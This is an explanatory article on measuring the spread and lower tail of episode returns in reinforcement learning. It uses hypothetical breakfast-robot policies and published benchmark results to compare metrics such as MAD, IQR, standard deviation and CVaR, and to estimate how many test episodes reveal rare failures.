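# Stable and Risky Policies in Reinforcement Learning: What the Distribution of Episode Returns Shows

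## Episodes, returns and three kinds of variation

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and changes its behaviour to get higher scores. Engineers have used it to train robots and programs that play Go and the video game Dota. A trained program's total score often varies from run to run. Over many runs these totals form a distribution, and two programs with the same average can have very different distributions. One may score close to the average every time, while the other scores above it on most runs and far below it on the rest.

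### Agents, policies and returns

OpenAI's *Part 1* introduces the standard vocabulary. An *agent*, the learner, acts in an *environment*. At each step the agent observes all or part of the environment's state, picks an action and receives a *reward*, which is a single number. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing an action based on what it observes. The policy is now usually a neural network, and training adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine what it computes. An *episode* (or *rollout*) is one run of the policy from a starting state to an end, and the *return* is the total reward collected during the episode.

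The Farama Foundation's *Walker2D*, for example, is a simulated two-legged robot that moves in a vertical plane. Six hinges join its torso, two thighs, two lower legs and two feet. At each step, which lasts 0.008 seconds of simulated time, the policy uses 17 numbers describing the robot's posture and speed to set the torque at each hinge. The robot earns 1 point per step for staying upright, plus its forward speed in metres per second, minus an effort penalty of at most 0.006 points. An episode lasts 1,000 steps unless the torso drops below a height of 0.8 metres or tips more than one radian (about 57 degrees) from vertical, which in practice means that the robot has fallen.

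A robot that walks at 3 metres per second for the whole episode earns about 4 points a step, for a return near 4,000. If it falls at step 200, its return is about 800. The scoring rule has no penalty for falling, so the robot loses only the 3,200 points it would have earned by staying on its feet. A fall like this is a *catastrophic failure*, an event that ends the episode or leaves the agent earning almost nothing from then on.

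Standard training looks for the policy with the highest *expected return*, the mean of the returns over all the episodes the policy might produce, each weighted by its probability. In symbols, if $R$ is the return of one episode and $r_t$ the reward at step $t$,

$$R = \sum_{t} r_t, \qquad J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R],$$

where $J(\pi)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$. (Some definitions multiply each later reward by a discount factor, so that a point now counts for more than a point later. The walker's totals above are plain sums.) Nobody can compute the expectation exactly for a task of any complexity, so researchers run the policy a number of times and average.

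### Why one policy earns different returns

We need an average because episodes vary. *Beyond Expected Return* (Flageat, Lim and Cully, 2023) lists six places where randomness can enter. For the walker, the first is its starting posture, since the Farama Foundation's simulator shifts every initial position and velocity by a random amount of up to 0.005. The environment may also respond unpredictably, so that the same push on the same floor sometimes slips. The sensors may give the wrong joint angle, and the motors may deliver a slightly different torque from the one the policy specified. The speed measurement used to calculate the reward may be noisy. Finally, random disturbances may change the policy's parameters.

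The policy can also add randomness. A *deterministic* policy always picks the same action in the same state, while a *stochastic* one draws its action from a probability distribution. One policy can therefore produce different episodes from the same start, as Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues (2026) point out in *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning*. Evaluators can sometimes turn this randomness off. Flageat and colleagues did so for SAC (soft actor-critic), a popular algorithm that trains stochastic policies, to compare it fairly with algorithms that train deterministic ones. The measured spread of returns therefore depends partly on the test setup.

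Small disturbances matter because their effects can compound as a robot walks. A slightly different joint angle at the start changes where the foot lands, so the next stride begins from a different posture. Over the hundreds of steps that remain, the difference can die out or grow, depending on the gait.

If the policy and environment are deterministic and the starting state is fixed, every episode produces the same return, because each state determines the action and the two together determine the next state. The distribution of returns is then a single point. Flageat and colleagues note that the return is also constant when randomness exists but never influences it, for instance because the randomness affects only states that the agent cannot reach. An unvarying score is therefore weak evidence of a careful policy, since it may mean only that nothing in the test varied.

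### Two policies with the same mean

Flageat and colleagues use a hypothetical breakfast-cooking robot to show how two policies with the same expected return can differ. One policy cooks the best breakfast ever made 85% of the time and burns the eggs the other 15%, or about once a week. The other cooks a plainer breakfast every day.

Numbers make the comparison exact. Let policy A score 100 in 85% of episodes and 0 in the remaining 15%. Let policy B score anywhere between 75 and 95, with every value in that range equally likely. Then

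$$J(A) = 0.85 \times 100 + 0.15 \times 0 = 85, \qquad J(B) = \frac{75 + 95}{2} = 85.$$

Policy A's mean return is 85, but no episode scores near that. Policy B's mean is in the middle of its actual returns, the lowest of which is 75. On any given morning A beats B with probability 0.85, so someone who watched only a few breakfasts could easily conclude that A is the better policy.

A training algorithm that maximises expected return does not favour either of these policies. Flageat and colleagues suppose that most people who have to eat the breakfast would prefer B. Policy A follows a *high-variance strategy*, meaning its returns vary widely because it mixes high scores with severe failures. Policy B is a *stable policy*, meaning its returns vary little between episodes and have no heavy lower tail (a sizeable probability of outcomes far below the rest).

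### Three things called stability

Researchers also use "stable" for other properties, and a claim about one is easy to misread as a claim about another. These properties differ in what the analyst holds fixed and what the analyst lets vary.

*Stability across episodes* is the property that B has and A lacks. To measure it, the analyst freezes the policy's parameters, runs the policy many times and looks at how much the returns vary. Flageat and colleagues call this property policy reproducibility.

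*Stability under small parameter changes* describes how much a policy's return varies when its parameters change slightly. To measure it, the analyst applies a single training step, based on a random batch of data, and records the return of the altered policy. Repeating this many times from the same original parameters, with a new batch each time, gives the *post-update return distribution*. Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer (2026), in *Moments Matter*, distinguish it from the return distribution of a fixed policy by the source of the randomness. Random transitions, starting conditions and reward noise come from the environment, while the choice of batch and the exploration noise added during training come from the algorithm. Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood*, found that one such step can change the return greatly even when the policy and the environment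 are both deterministic, as with a simulated hopping robot whose fast gait was prone to failure after an update.

*Stability of training* concerns the process that produces policies, both within a training run and across runs. Within a single run, Echevarrieta and colleagues describe policies that improve, deteriorate and recover as the updates go on. The final policy may be worse than an earlier one, yet many experimenters report only the last. Across runs, the same algorithm can produce different policies for the same task because its random choices differ. A *seed* is the number that fixes those choices. Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compared three policies from separate training runs of one algorithm on a simulated running robot, the cheetah, starting each from the same posture. One began with a small hop, another walked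 at first, and the third made a medium hop and then a larger jump. The algorithm performs well on this task, so a table of scores would have revealed little of this difference. On a harder task, making a one-legged robot hop, the scores differ too. Hussing and colleagues cite published mean returns from 250 to 500, with confidence intervals often half as large as the means.

A policy can have one of these properties without the others. A deterministic policy in a deterministic environment gets the same return in every episode, yet Rahn and colleagues' result means that a tiny change to its parameters may sharply lower that return. In contrast, a walker that is shoved harder than any gait could withstand in 15% of episodes will have returns that vary from episode to episode, but small changes to its parameters may not affect that variation.

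Experiments also show that a smooth and repeatable training process does not guarantee a policy with steady returns. In *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019) tested five algorithms on a set of simulated-robot tasks. They trained each algorithm 30 times per task, then ran the final policy from each training run 30 times. SAC and another algorithm, TD3, had the best typical performance, and SAC was more reliable than TD3 on every measure taken during training. But both ranked relatively poorly on reliability across rollouts of their final, frozen policies. Because these rankings only compare the five algorithms, a poor rank gives little information about how often the robots fell.

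The distinction determines whether engineers can avoid failures by selecting among trained policies. Suppose one laboratory trains many policies and every run yields a copy of policy A, which scores 100 in 85% of episodes and 0 in the rest. In a second laboratory, 85% of the runs yield a policy that always scores 100 and 15% yield a policy that always scores 0. If each laboratory pools its episodes, the two histograms will be the same. But in the second laboratory, one test episode per policy identifies the bad ones, so the engineers can discard them and use the rest with confidence. In the first, selection doesn't help because every policy has the same 15% chance of failure in each episode.

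Published error bars do not always show which of these situations applies. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) calculates the spread of 80 evaluation episodes for each of eight seeds, then the spread of the eight seed averages, and combines the two into a total standard deviation. This does not fully separate the sources of variation, because each seed's 80 episodes come from eight successive evaluations during training, with ten episodes in each. Some of the apparent variation between episodes may therefore come from changes in the policy between evaluations. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) reports only the variation over repeated evaluations of one checkpoint (a saved copy of a model at one point in training). For a 14-billion-parameter model, the mean benchmark score is 0.295 and the standard deviation is 0.009. The paper notes that such figures do not estimate the variation between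 independent training seeds, so a second training run might have scored well outside that range.

### When steadiness has a price

Returns can be random without forcing a choice between a policy with a high average return and one with steady returns. Suppose the walker's only source of noise is a faulty speedometer that adds a random error with a mean of zero to every reward. Over 1,000 steps, these errors produce the same spread of returns for every policy that completes the episode. The policy with the higher mean is then ahead by the same margin in unlucky episodes as in lucky ones, so cautious and reckless buyers would choose the same policy. Flageat and colleagues call such environments *homoscedastic*, meaning that the return distributions of all policies have the same shape.

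The effect of a random starting posture, by contrast, depends on the policy's behaviour. A slow, upright gait may absorb a small displacement that would tip over a fast, leaning one, so the same disturbance gives the two policies different distributions of returns. An environment is *heteroscedastic* when the effect of its noise depends on behaviour in this way. A trade-off between performance and steadiness can arise only in such environments.

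The two are harder to separate in practice than in the definition. If a fall can end an episode early, even the faulty speedometer affects policies unequally, since a robot that falls at step 200 collects only 200 errors. Noise in the reward can also act indirectly, by changing what the agent learns. Flageat and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot, the Ant, with noisy rewards and then measured how far a policy's returns typically lay from their own median. The typical distance was 78.34 points for SAC and 0.34 for evolution strategies, a family of algorithms that try random variations of a policy's parameters and move towards those that earn more. Both faced the same noise in the final test, so the noise alone can hardly have added more than a fraction of a point. The rest of SAC's spread presumably came from the policies it had learned.

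A heteroscedastic environment can force a trade-off between high and steady returns, but it doesn't always. When Flageat and colleagues added noise to the Ant's actions, SAC averaged 6,752 points with a typical deviation of about 119. Their variant of evolution strategies, designed to reward low spread as well as high return, averaged 4,790 with a deviation of 0.55. Choosing between the two means deciding whether steadiness is worth almost 2,000 points per episode, which depends on how much harm a low-scoring episode does. On another robot, the HalfCheetah, with noise in the starting state, TD3 averaged 3,400 points with a deviation of 100, while ordinary evolution strategies averaged 2,457 with a deviation of 154. TD3 was better on both measures, so there was no trade-off.

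Low spread is also easy to achieve if nothing else matters. A walker that balances on the spot and never takes a step collects 1 point for staying upright at each of 1,000 steps, so it earns about 1,000 in every episode. A walker that moves at 3 metres per second but falls at step 200 in 15% of its episodes has a mean return of $0.85 \times 4{,}000 + 0.15 \times 800 = 3{,}520$, and even its failed episodes earn 800. Someone who ranked the two by spread alone would still choose the motionless walker. Hussing and colleagues make the same point about consistency across training runs. An algorithm that always outputs the same policy is trivially consistent, so they require a second criterion as well, such as high return.

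Real experiments also produce policies that perform consistently but badly. When Flageat and colleagues disturbed the parameters of the Ant's policy, their spread-reducing variant of evolution strategies produced returns with a typical deviation of 0.00, the lowest in the comparison. But its mean return was 6.11, against more than 5,000 when only the starting state was noisy. None of the other algorithms learned the task when the parameters were disturbed either; SAC averaged −537.

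## Measures of spread and of the lower tail

The two breakfast-cooking policies, A and B, both average 85 points. A scores 100 in 85% of episodes and 0 in the rest, while B scores anywhere from 75 to 95. Choosing between them requires a measure besides the mean, and there are several. B is much steadier by some of these measures, but A is perfectly steady by others, so the choice of measure can change which policy looks steadier.

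### Standard deviation, IQR and MAD

The *standard deviation* is the most familiar measure of spread. If $R$ is the return of one episode and $\mu$ is its mean, then

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\left[(R-\mu)^2\right]}.$$

The quantity under the root is the *variance*. Squaring gives distant episodes a heavy weight. A's successes lie 15 points above its mean and its failures 85 points below, so

$$\sigma_A = \sqrt{0.85 \times 15^2 + 0.15 \times 85^2} = \sqrt{1275} \approx 35.7.$$

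The failures are 15% of the episodes but account for 85% of the variance. B's returns are uniformly distributed over a 20-point range, so $\sigma_B = 20/\sqrt{12} \approx 5.8$.

The *interquartile range* (IQR) is the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles, or the width of the middle half of the returns:

$$\mathrm{IQR} = Q_{75} - Q_{25}.$$

B's interquartile range (IQR) is $90 - 80 = 10$. The lowest 15% of A's returns are 0 and the rest are 100, so the 25th and 75th percentiles are both 100 and the IQR is 0.

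The *median absolute deviation* (MAD) is the median distance of the returns from their own median:

$$\mathrm{MAD} = \mathrm{median}\left(\,\left|R - \mathrm{median}(R)\right|\,\right).$$

B's median is 85 and the distances from it are spread evenly from 0 to 10, so its MAD is 5. More than half of A's episodes score exactly 100, so its median is 100, more than half of the distances from it are 0, and its MAD is 0.

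A's IQR and MAD are both 0 in the exact distribution of its scores, so testing more episodes would not change them. For a policy with two possible scores, like A, the IQR stays at 0 until failures reach a quarter of all episodes. The MAD stays at 0 until they reach half, so it would be 0 even for a robot that burned the eggs on 49% of mornings.

Researchers choose the IQR and MAD because a few outliers barely affect them. Flageat and colleagues argue that experimenters usually evaluate a policy only a few times, so one or two outliers could badly distort an estimate of the standard deviation. Chan and colleagues instead point out that scores collected during training often form two clusters, one near the starting level and one near the final level, which a standard deviation describes poorly. They prefer the IQR to the MAD because it suits skewed distributions better.

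Any statistic that is insensitive to rare extreme values is also insensitive to rare catastrophic failures. Ignoring outliers makes sense when they are probably bad measurements, but a burned breakfast is a real outcome, and the one the user wants to know about.

Flageat and colleagues sometimes expand MAD as "mean absolute deviation", although their formula uses medians. The mean absolute deviation, which is the average distance from the mean, is 25.5 for A and 5 for B, so a reader who took the expansion literally would wrongly expect MAD to reflect A's failures.

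### The lower confidence bound

Flageat and colleagues propose replacing the mean with a single score that also takes account of spread. They borrow it from Bayesian optimisation, a method of searching for good settings with few trials, and call it the *lower confidence bound* (LCB):

$$\mathrm{LCB} = P - w\,S.$$

Here $P$ is a measure of typical performance, usually the mean return, $S$ is a measure of spread, and $w$ is a weight the user picks. At $w = 0$ the score is the mean. A larger weight is meant to express a stronger dislike of variation.

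Whether it does so depends on $S$. Flageat and colleagues use the MAD in their main results, which gives A a score of 85 at every weight and B a score of $85 - 5w$. A user who prefers B and raises the weight to reflect that preference therefore puts B further behind. The IQR gives the same order, with 85 for A and $85 - 10w$ for B. Flageat and colleagues recommend using the median instead of the mean for $P$ when there are few evaluations, but here that puts B even further behind, because A then starts from 100. If $P$ is the mean and $S$ is the standard deviation, A scores $85 - 35.7w$ and B scores $85 - 5.8w$, so B is ahead at every positive weight.

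### When the surprises are good

The standard deviation gets A and B the right way round, but it fails on another kind of policy. Let policy C score 80 in 90% of episodes and 130 in the remaining 10%. Its mean is again 85, and its standard deviation is

$$\sigma_C = \sqrt{0.9 \times 5^2 + 0.1 \times 45^2} = 15.$$

That is more than twice B's 5.8, so C is riskier by this measure. Yet C never scores below 80, whereas a quarter of B's breakfasts do. Nearly all of C's variance comes from unusually good breakfasts. The LCB has the same problem. With a weight of 2 on the standard deviation, it is 55 for C and 73.5 for B, although C's worst possible return is 25 points above its supposed lower bound.

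*Skewness* shows on which side of the mean the long tail lies. Jabs and colleagues define it, along with a companion measure called *kurtosis*, as

$$\mathrm{Skew} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[(R-\mu)^3]}{\sigma^3}, \qquad \mathrm{Kurt} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[(R-\mu)^4]}{\sigma^4}.$$

Skewness uses the cube of each return's distance from the mean, which keeps the sign, so a long lower tail makes skewness negative and a long upper tail makes it positive. It is −1.96 for A, 0 for B and 2.67 for C. Kurtosis uses the fourth power, which removes the sign, so it measures how heavy the tails are without showing which tail is heavier. It is 4.8 for A, 1.8 for B and 8.1 for C. C has the highest kurtosis because some of its returns are unusually high, which is desirable.

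Neither skewness nor kurtosis measures how much the returns differ, because dividing by a power of $\sigma$ removes the scale. A policy that scored 100 in 85% of episodes and 99 in the rest would have the same skewness and kurtosis as A. An analyst can use skewness to decide which tail to examine, but still has to look at the returns in it.

The *left-tail probability* is a more direct measure. It is the chance of a return below half of the most common return:

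$$\mathrm{LTP} = \Pr\left(R < \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{mode}(R)\right).$$

A's left-tail probability is 15%, because its most common return is 100 and 15% of its episodes return less than half of that. C's is 0, because none of its episodes fall below its threshold of 40. B has no single most common return, but its returns all lie between 75 and 95, so none is less than half of any other and its left-tail probability is also 0.

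This measure counts failures but ignores how bad they are. If A's bad breakfasts scored 49 instead of 0, its left-tail probability would still be 15%, and if they scored 51 it would be 0. The measure also requires a positive typical return. If a policy's most common return is −500, the failure threshold is half of that, −250, so ordinary episodes would count as failures.

### The average of the worst episodes

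*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) takes into account how low the worst returns fall. At level $\alpha$, it is the average return over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of episodes. To estimate it at 10% from 100 episodes, an analyst sorts the returns and averages the lowest ten. The returns in A's worst tenth are all 0, so its 10% CVaR is 0. Those in B's worst tenth range from 75 to 77 and average 76, and those in C's are all 80. The order from best to worst is now C, B, A.

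CVaR comes from finance, where many authors call it *expected shortfall*. *Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Tasche, 2001) presented it as a replacement for *value at risk*, the measure that banks then used. Value at risk is a percentile, the smallest loss among the worst cases, so it doesn't depend on how large the losses beyond that point are. The 10th percentile of B's returns is 77 and would still be 77 if every episode below it scored 0, but B's 10% CVaR would drop from 76 to 0.

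| Measure | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 85 | 85 | 85 |
| Standard deviation | 35.7 | 5.8 | 15 |
| IQR | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| MAD | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Skewness | −1.96 | 0 | 2.67 |
| Left-tail probability | 15% | 0 | 0 |
| CVaR at 10% | 0 | 76 | 80 |
| CVaR at 25% | 40 | 77.5 | 80 |

A's 25% CVaR needs some care. Its worst quarter contains 15 failures and 10 perfect breakfasts in every 100 episodes, so the average is $10 \times 100 / 25 = 40$. The formula that reinforcement learning papers commonly print gives a different answer. Chan and colleagues write it as

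$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R) = \mathbb{E}\left[R \mid R \le q_\alpha\right],$$

where $q_\alpha$ is the $\alpha$-quantile, the return that marks off the lowest fraction $\alpha$. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) prints the same expression for costs, with the upper tail in place of the lower. For A, the 25% quantile is 100. Every episode A ever produces scores 100 or less, so the formula averages all of them and returns 85. An analyst who relied on it would conclude that A's worst quarter is as good as its overall mean.

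Acerbi and Tasche identified the cause. When many outcomes share the value $q_\alpha$, the condition $R \le q_\alpha$ covers more than the fraction $\alpha$ of cases. Their corrected definition subtracts the excess. Written for returns instead of losses, it is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\Big(\mathbb{E}\left[R\,\mathbf{1}_{R \le q_\alpha}\right] - q_\alpha\left(\Pr(R \le q_\alpha) - \alpha\right)\Big),$$

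where $\mathbf{1}_{R \le q_\alpha}$ is 1 when the return is at or below the quantile and 0 otherwise. For A at 25% this is $(85 - 100 \times 0.75)/0.25 = 40$, as it should be. They also give an equivalent form, the average of all the quantiles up to $\alpha$:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha q_p \, dp.$$

The corrected measure changes smoothly with $\alpha$, but the conditional formula can jump. At $\alpha = 14\%$, both give 0 for A. At 16%, the conditional formula gives 85, while the true average of the worst 16% is 6.25.

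When returns vary continuously, ties have probability zero and the two definitions agree. A walking robot whose reward includes its exact speed will seldom earn the same return twice, so the error is probably negligible in most robot experiments. It can be large for tasks scored as pass or fail, or for games with a maximum score that the policy often reaches. Code can avoid the error by sorting the returns and averaging the lowest fraction, instead of selecting every episode at or below a threshold.

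### Comparing every level at once

CVaR depends on a chosen level. *Stochastic dominance* avoids that choice by comparing whole distributions. *Beyond Expectations* (Cen, Mei and colleagues, 2024) defines one policy as dominating another in the *first order* if its return is no more likely to fall below any given threshold. If two policies have the same mean, neither can dominate the other unless their distributions are identical, so first-order dominance cannot rank A, B and C.

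*Second-order* dominance is a weaker condition than first-order dominance. One policy dominates another in this sense if its CVaR is at least as high at every level $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. B's CVaR is $75 + 10\alpha$, and A's is lower at every level below $\alpha = 1$, where both equal 85. B therefore dominates A, and anyone who dislikes risk, however mildly, should prefer it.

Neither B nor C dominates the other. C has the better CVaR at levels below 50%, both average 80 at 50%, and B is better above that. C does not dominate A either, because a person who gains nothing from scores above 100 would value C at $0.9 \times 80 + 0.1 \times 100 = 82$ and A at 85. That preference is coherent for someone who can tolerate burned eggs. Cen and colleagues stress that dominance provides only a *partial order*, in which some pairs have no ranking. They extend the idea so that a learning algorithm can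 use it, but an evaluator can use the missing rankings to see where the answer depends on the user's taste.

### Spread and tail in one grid

Chan and colleagues' 2019 framework was an early attempt to get researchers to report both spread and the lower tail. It uses an IQR to measure spread and a CVaR to measure the lower tail for each of three sources of variation.

| What varies | Spread | Lower tail |
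|---|---|---|
| Time within a training run | IQR of the changes in performance, in a sliding window | CVaR of the changes between evaluations; CVaR of the drop from the earlier peak |
| Training runs | IQR across runs | CVaR across runs |
| Episodes of a frozen policy | IQR across rollouts | CVaR across rollouts |

The IQR and CVaR are paired because the IQR excludes both tails of the return distribution and CVaR covers only the lower one. A researcher who reports just one of them can misjudge which policy is more reliable. For example, policy A is more reliable than policy B by the IQR but less reliable by the 10% CVaR.

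Chan and colleagues compared five algorithms (REINFORCE, DDPG, PPO, TD3 and SAC) in their robot experiment. They divided the spread and tail figures for each frozen policy by the policy's median performance, because higher scores also tend to vary more. They then ranked the algorithms within each task and averaged the ranks over tasks.

SAC and TD3 ranked relatively poorly across rollouts on both the IQR and the CVaR, so the result does not come from the IQR's insensitivity to rare failures. A second experiment, on 60 Atari games, showed a similar mismatch between performance and reliability. The Rainbow algorithm had significantly better median performance than the IQN algorithm, but IQN did better on many of the reliability measures.

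Averaged ranks can hide differences between tasks, so Chan and colleagues advise looking at each task separately. For instance, SAC was at least as consistent across training runs as the other algorithms on most of the robots, but slightly less consistent than them on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. A later, more specific claim about steady policies also fails on HalfCheetah.

### Do evolution strategies produce steadier policies?

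In experiments presented at AAAI in 2024, Flageat and colleagues ran each final policy for 256 episodes, far more than Chan and colleagues did. They trained ten seeds per algorithm on the four-legged Ant and on HalfCheetah. The base setting had random starting states. In four further settings, they added noise to the actions, the observations, the policy's parameters or the reward, and used the same noise in training and in the final test.

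The paper compares SAC and TD3 with ordinary evolution strategies (ES) and with its own spread-reducing variant, R-ES. R-ES runs each candidate policy 32 times and scores it on the mean and standard deviation of its returns, weighted equally. The text states that the ES-based approaches gave more reproducible policies for every kind of noise, citing their lower MADs as evidence.

On the Ant the paper's own figures bear this out. The MADs of ordinary ES run from 0.02 to 0.87 across the five settings, and those of R-ES are lower still. SAC's run from 1.70 to 119, and TD3's from 0.74 to 144. On HalfCheetah the pattern is different:

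| HalfCheetah setting | ES | R-ES | SAC | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random starts only | 154 | 100 | 151 | 100 |
| Action noise | 182 | 134 | 210 | 139 |
| Observation noise | 193 | 127 | 280 | 230 |
| Parameter noise | 200 | 135 | 126 | 174 |
| Reward noise | 184 | 129 | 207 | 141 |

TD3 has a lower MAD than ordinary ES in four of the five settings, and a higher mean return in three of those four. ES has the lower MAD only under observation noise. R-ES does better than ordinary ES. It has the lowest MAD in three settings and ties with TD3 when only the starts are random, but SAC has a lower MAD under parameter noise. An appendix to the paper partly acknowledges this, noting that ES looks much less reproducible on HalfCheetah than on the Ant. The evidence therefore supports the narrower claim that evolution strategies gave steadier policies on the Ant, and that explicitly rewarding steadiness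 helped on HalfCheetah.

ES maximises the average return of many randomly altered copies of a policy. Flageat and colleagues suggest that this makes ES steady, because it favours policies whose near neighbours also do well and avoids regions where returns are higher but less dependable. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) independently supports the claim about near neighbours. It reports how far random changes to a policy's parameters can go before half of the altered copies can no longer solve the task. That distance is 2.2 to 5.7 times as great for ES as for PPO, depending on the thresholds chosen. But results on HalfCheetah suggest that such tolerance does not guarantee steady returns from one episode to the next.

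#### What a MAD of 119 leaves out

On the Ant under action noise, SAC's MAD of 119 is less than 2% of its mean return of 6,752. A user who looked only at the MAD might reasonably conclude that SAC's 2,000-point advantage over R-ES comes with trivial variation.

Under action noise, SAC's returns have a standard deviation of about 1,600 points, nearly a quarter of the mean. This estimate is half the difference between the mean and the LCB in the appendix, which puts a weight of 2 on the standard deviation. If the returns followed a bell curve, a MAD of 119 would correspond to a standard deviation of only about 177. The excess must come from episodes far from the median, and most of those are probably bad ones, since SAC's median return in this setting (7,360) is above its mean.

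TD3 on the Ant with random starts is the most extreme case. Its MAD is only 0.74, as if the returns were nearly identical, but its standard deviation is about 800. The median is 5,058 and the mean is 4,796. If nine episodes in ten scored almost the same and the tenth scored 2,700 points lower, the mean would be 270 points below the median and the standard deviation would be 810, close to the reported values. The actual failures could have a different pattern, because the published figures combine ten policies, but such a small MAD and such a large standard deviation can occur together only if some returns are very low or very high.

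The MAD leaves out a policy's rare failures, and the way the paper combines seeds may hide more failures. Each figure is an *interquartile mean*, the average of the middle half of the ten seeds, so the two or three worst policies have no effect on it.

On the Ant, ES is steadier than SAC and TD3 in all five settings by both the MAD and the standard deviation, although its advantage over SAC under action noise shrinks from a factor of about 140 on the MAD to about 9 on the standard deviation. On HalfCheetah, TD3 is steadier than ordinary ES in the same four settings by either measure. The comparison between TD3 and R-ES with random starts changes most. The two tie at 100 on the MAD, but TD3's standard deviation is about 590 and that of R-ES is about 210.

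The effect of a weight in the LCB also depends on which measure of spread it multiplies. Under action noise on the Ant, R-ES overtakes SAC at a weight of about 17 with the MAD and about 1.3 with the standard deviation, so a weight can't be interpreted unless its measure of spread is also reported. Flageat and colleagues used weights as high as 2,000 on the Ant, where the MADs of the evolution strategies are below one point.

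### What researchers report in 2025 and 2026

Most comparisons still rest on averages. According to *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025), researchers who test algorithms on video games mostly rank them by scores scaled against human performance and pooled over games and seeds. Gaur, Deshkar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-Driven Metrics for Reinforcement Learning*, also describe mean reward as the usual primary measure and argue that it is inadequate alone. For policies that manage a simulated epidemic, they instead add up an algorithm's ranks on five measures, including its median reward and how many different situations it explored. None of these measures covers the spread or the lower tail of returns.

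Robust summaries can make the omission worse. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) recommends reporting the median reward over at least five training runs to avoid the influence of outliers. With five runs, two could fail completely without changing the median. That may be acceptable to a researcher interested in an algorithm's typical performance, but a laboratory paying for the training would want to know about the failed runs.

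Many experiments already collect the data needed for better measures. *Beyond Temporal Proximity* (2026) describes evaluations of 100 episodes at each of the last 25 stages of training, or 2,500 episodes per seed. The published summary averages these episodes for each seed, then gives the mean and standard deviation of the three seed averages. That standard deviation describes differences between training runs and leaves out the spread between episodes.

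Other recent work treats each episode as a separate observation. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) tested every policy on the same 100 episodes, so the policies could be compared episode by episode. An episode that is hard for every policy then affects both sides of a comparison equally. The paper reports standard deviations across episodes but does not estimate variation across seeds, on the ground that eight seeds are too few. *DiffCVaR* (2026), which studies robots that move among obstacles, reports the average return and the percentages of trials that end in success, collision and timeout. A collision rate is easy to interpret and does not depend on how the reward function scores a crash.

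Chan and colleagues' measures also remain in use. Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026), in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, applied them to agents that defend simulated computer networks. They say earlier work in this field had reported only the mean reward and its variance. They trained 25 agents in each configuration, ran each final policy for 1,000 episodes and averaged the most extreme 5%, or 50 episodes. At the same level, Chan and colleagues' 30 rollouts would have left one or two in the tail. Bates and colleagues give the conditional definition of CVaR, so ties could matter, especially because their score counts whole machines.

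Bates and colleagues also replaced the return with a different score, the largest number of machines the attacker controlled during each step. The simulators calculate the reward only at the end of a step, so an attacker can take over a machine and lose it again within a step without affecting the return. Higher scores are worse, so the worst cases lie in the upper tail. Agents trained on a simple reward, +1 when no machine was compromised and −1 when all were, lost the fewest machines on average. They report that such sparse rewards also produce policies with lower risk, if the rewards match the defender's goal and the agent encounters them often enough.

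### Choosing a measure

The mean is enough for someone who runs a policy thousands of times and cares only about the total. Over 1,000 independent breakfasts, A's expected total is 85,000 with a standard deviation of about 1,130, or 1.3%, because good and bad mornings largely cancel out. A's variability therefore matters very little in this situation, unless a single failure can do lasting damage.

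The IQR and the MAD measure how much ordinary episodes differ from one another. They are useful for planning around typical behaviour, such as how long a delivery robot usually takes, and for data with faulty readings. They can't establish that a policy is safe, so a low value should always come with a count of the episodes that fell outside the usual range. The standard deviation responds to failures, but it responds equally to unusually high returns, so it should come with the skewness or a histogram.

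A failure rate measures how often a policy fails, with a threshold taken from the task, such as a fall or a collision. When the experimenter has only the returns, the left-tail probability can be used instead. CVaR measures how bad the failures are, but it combines frequency and depth, which can mislead when the level is much larger than the failure rate. For example, if a policy scores 100 in 99% of episodes and 0 in the other 1%, its worst tenth contains one failure for every nine perfect scores, so its 10% CVaR is 90, well above B's 76. A user who cannot accept a single burned breakfast would still choose B. At a level of 1%, the CVaR of this policy is 0 and B's is 75.1, so it makes sense to calculate CVaR at several levels, including one no larger than the failure rate that worries the user.

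## How many episodes reveal a rare failure

Policies A, B and C are invented, so anyone can calculate their tails exactly. An evaluator of a real policy has only the test episodes. If the policy can fail but did not fail in those episodes, the possibility of failure does not affect the left-tail probability, the CVaR or any other statistic calculated from them.

### The chance of missing a failure

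Suppose that a policy fails in a fraction $p$ of its episodes, and that the episodes are independent, meaning that the outcome of one does not change the chances in another. Each episode passes without a failure with probability $1-p$, so the chance that a test of $n$ episodes contains no failure at all is

$$\Pr(\text{no failure in } n \text{ episodes}) = (1-p)^n.$$

Thirty episodes are enough to reveal that policy A burns the eggs 15% of the time, because the chance of seeing no burnt eggs in 30 episodes is $0.85^{30}$, which is less than 1%. They are too few for a policy that fails in 1% of its episodes, since the chance of seeing no failure is then $0.99^{30} \approx 0.74$. Chan and colleagues ran each frozen policy 30 times, so their robot experiment would have missed a failure this rare in about three policies out of four. Flageat and colleagues' 256 episodes would usually reveal a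 1% failure, but would miss a 0.1% failure 77% of the time.

| Episodes in the test | Chance of missing a 1% failure | 0.1% failure | 0.01% failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 74% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 50 | 61% | 95% | 99.5% |
| 256 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% | 90% |
| 3,000 | almost 0 | 5% | 74% |

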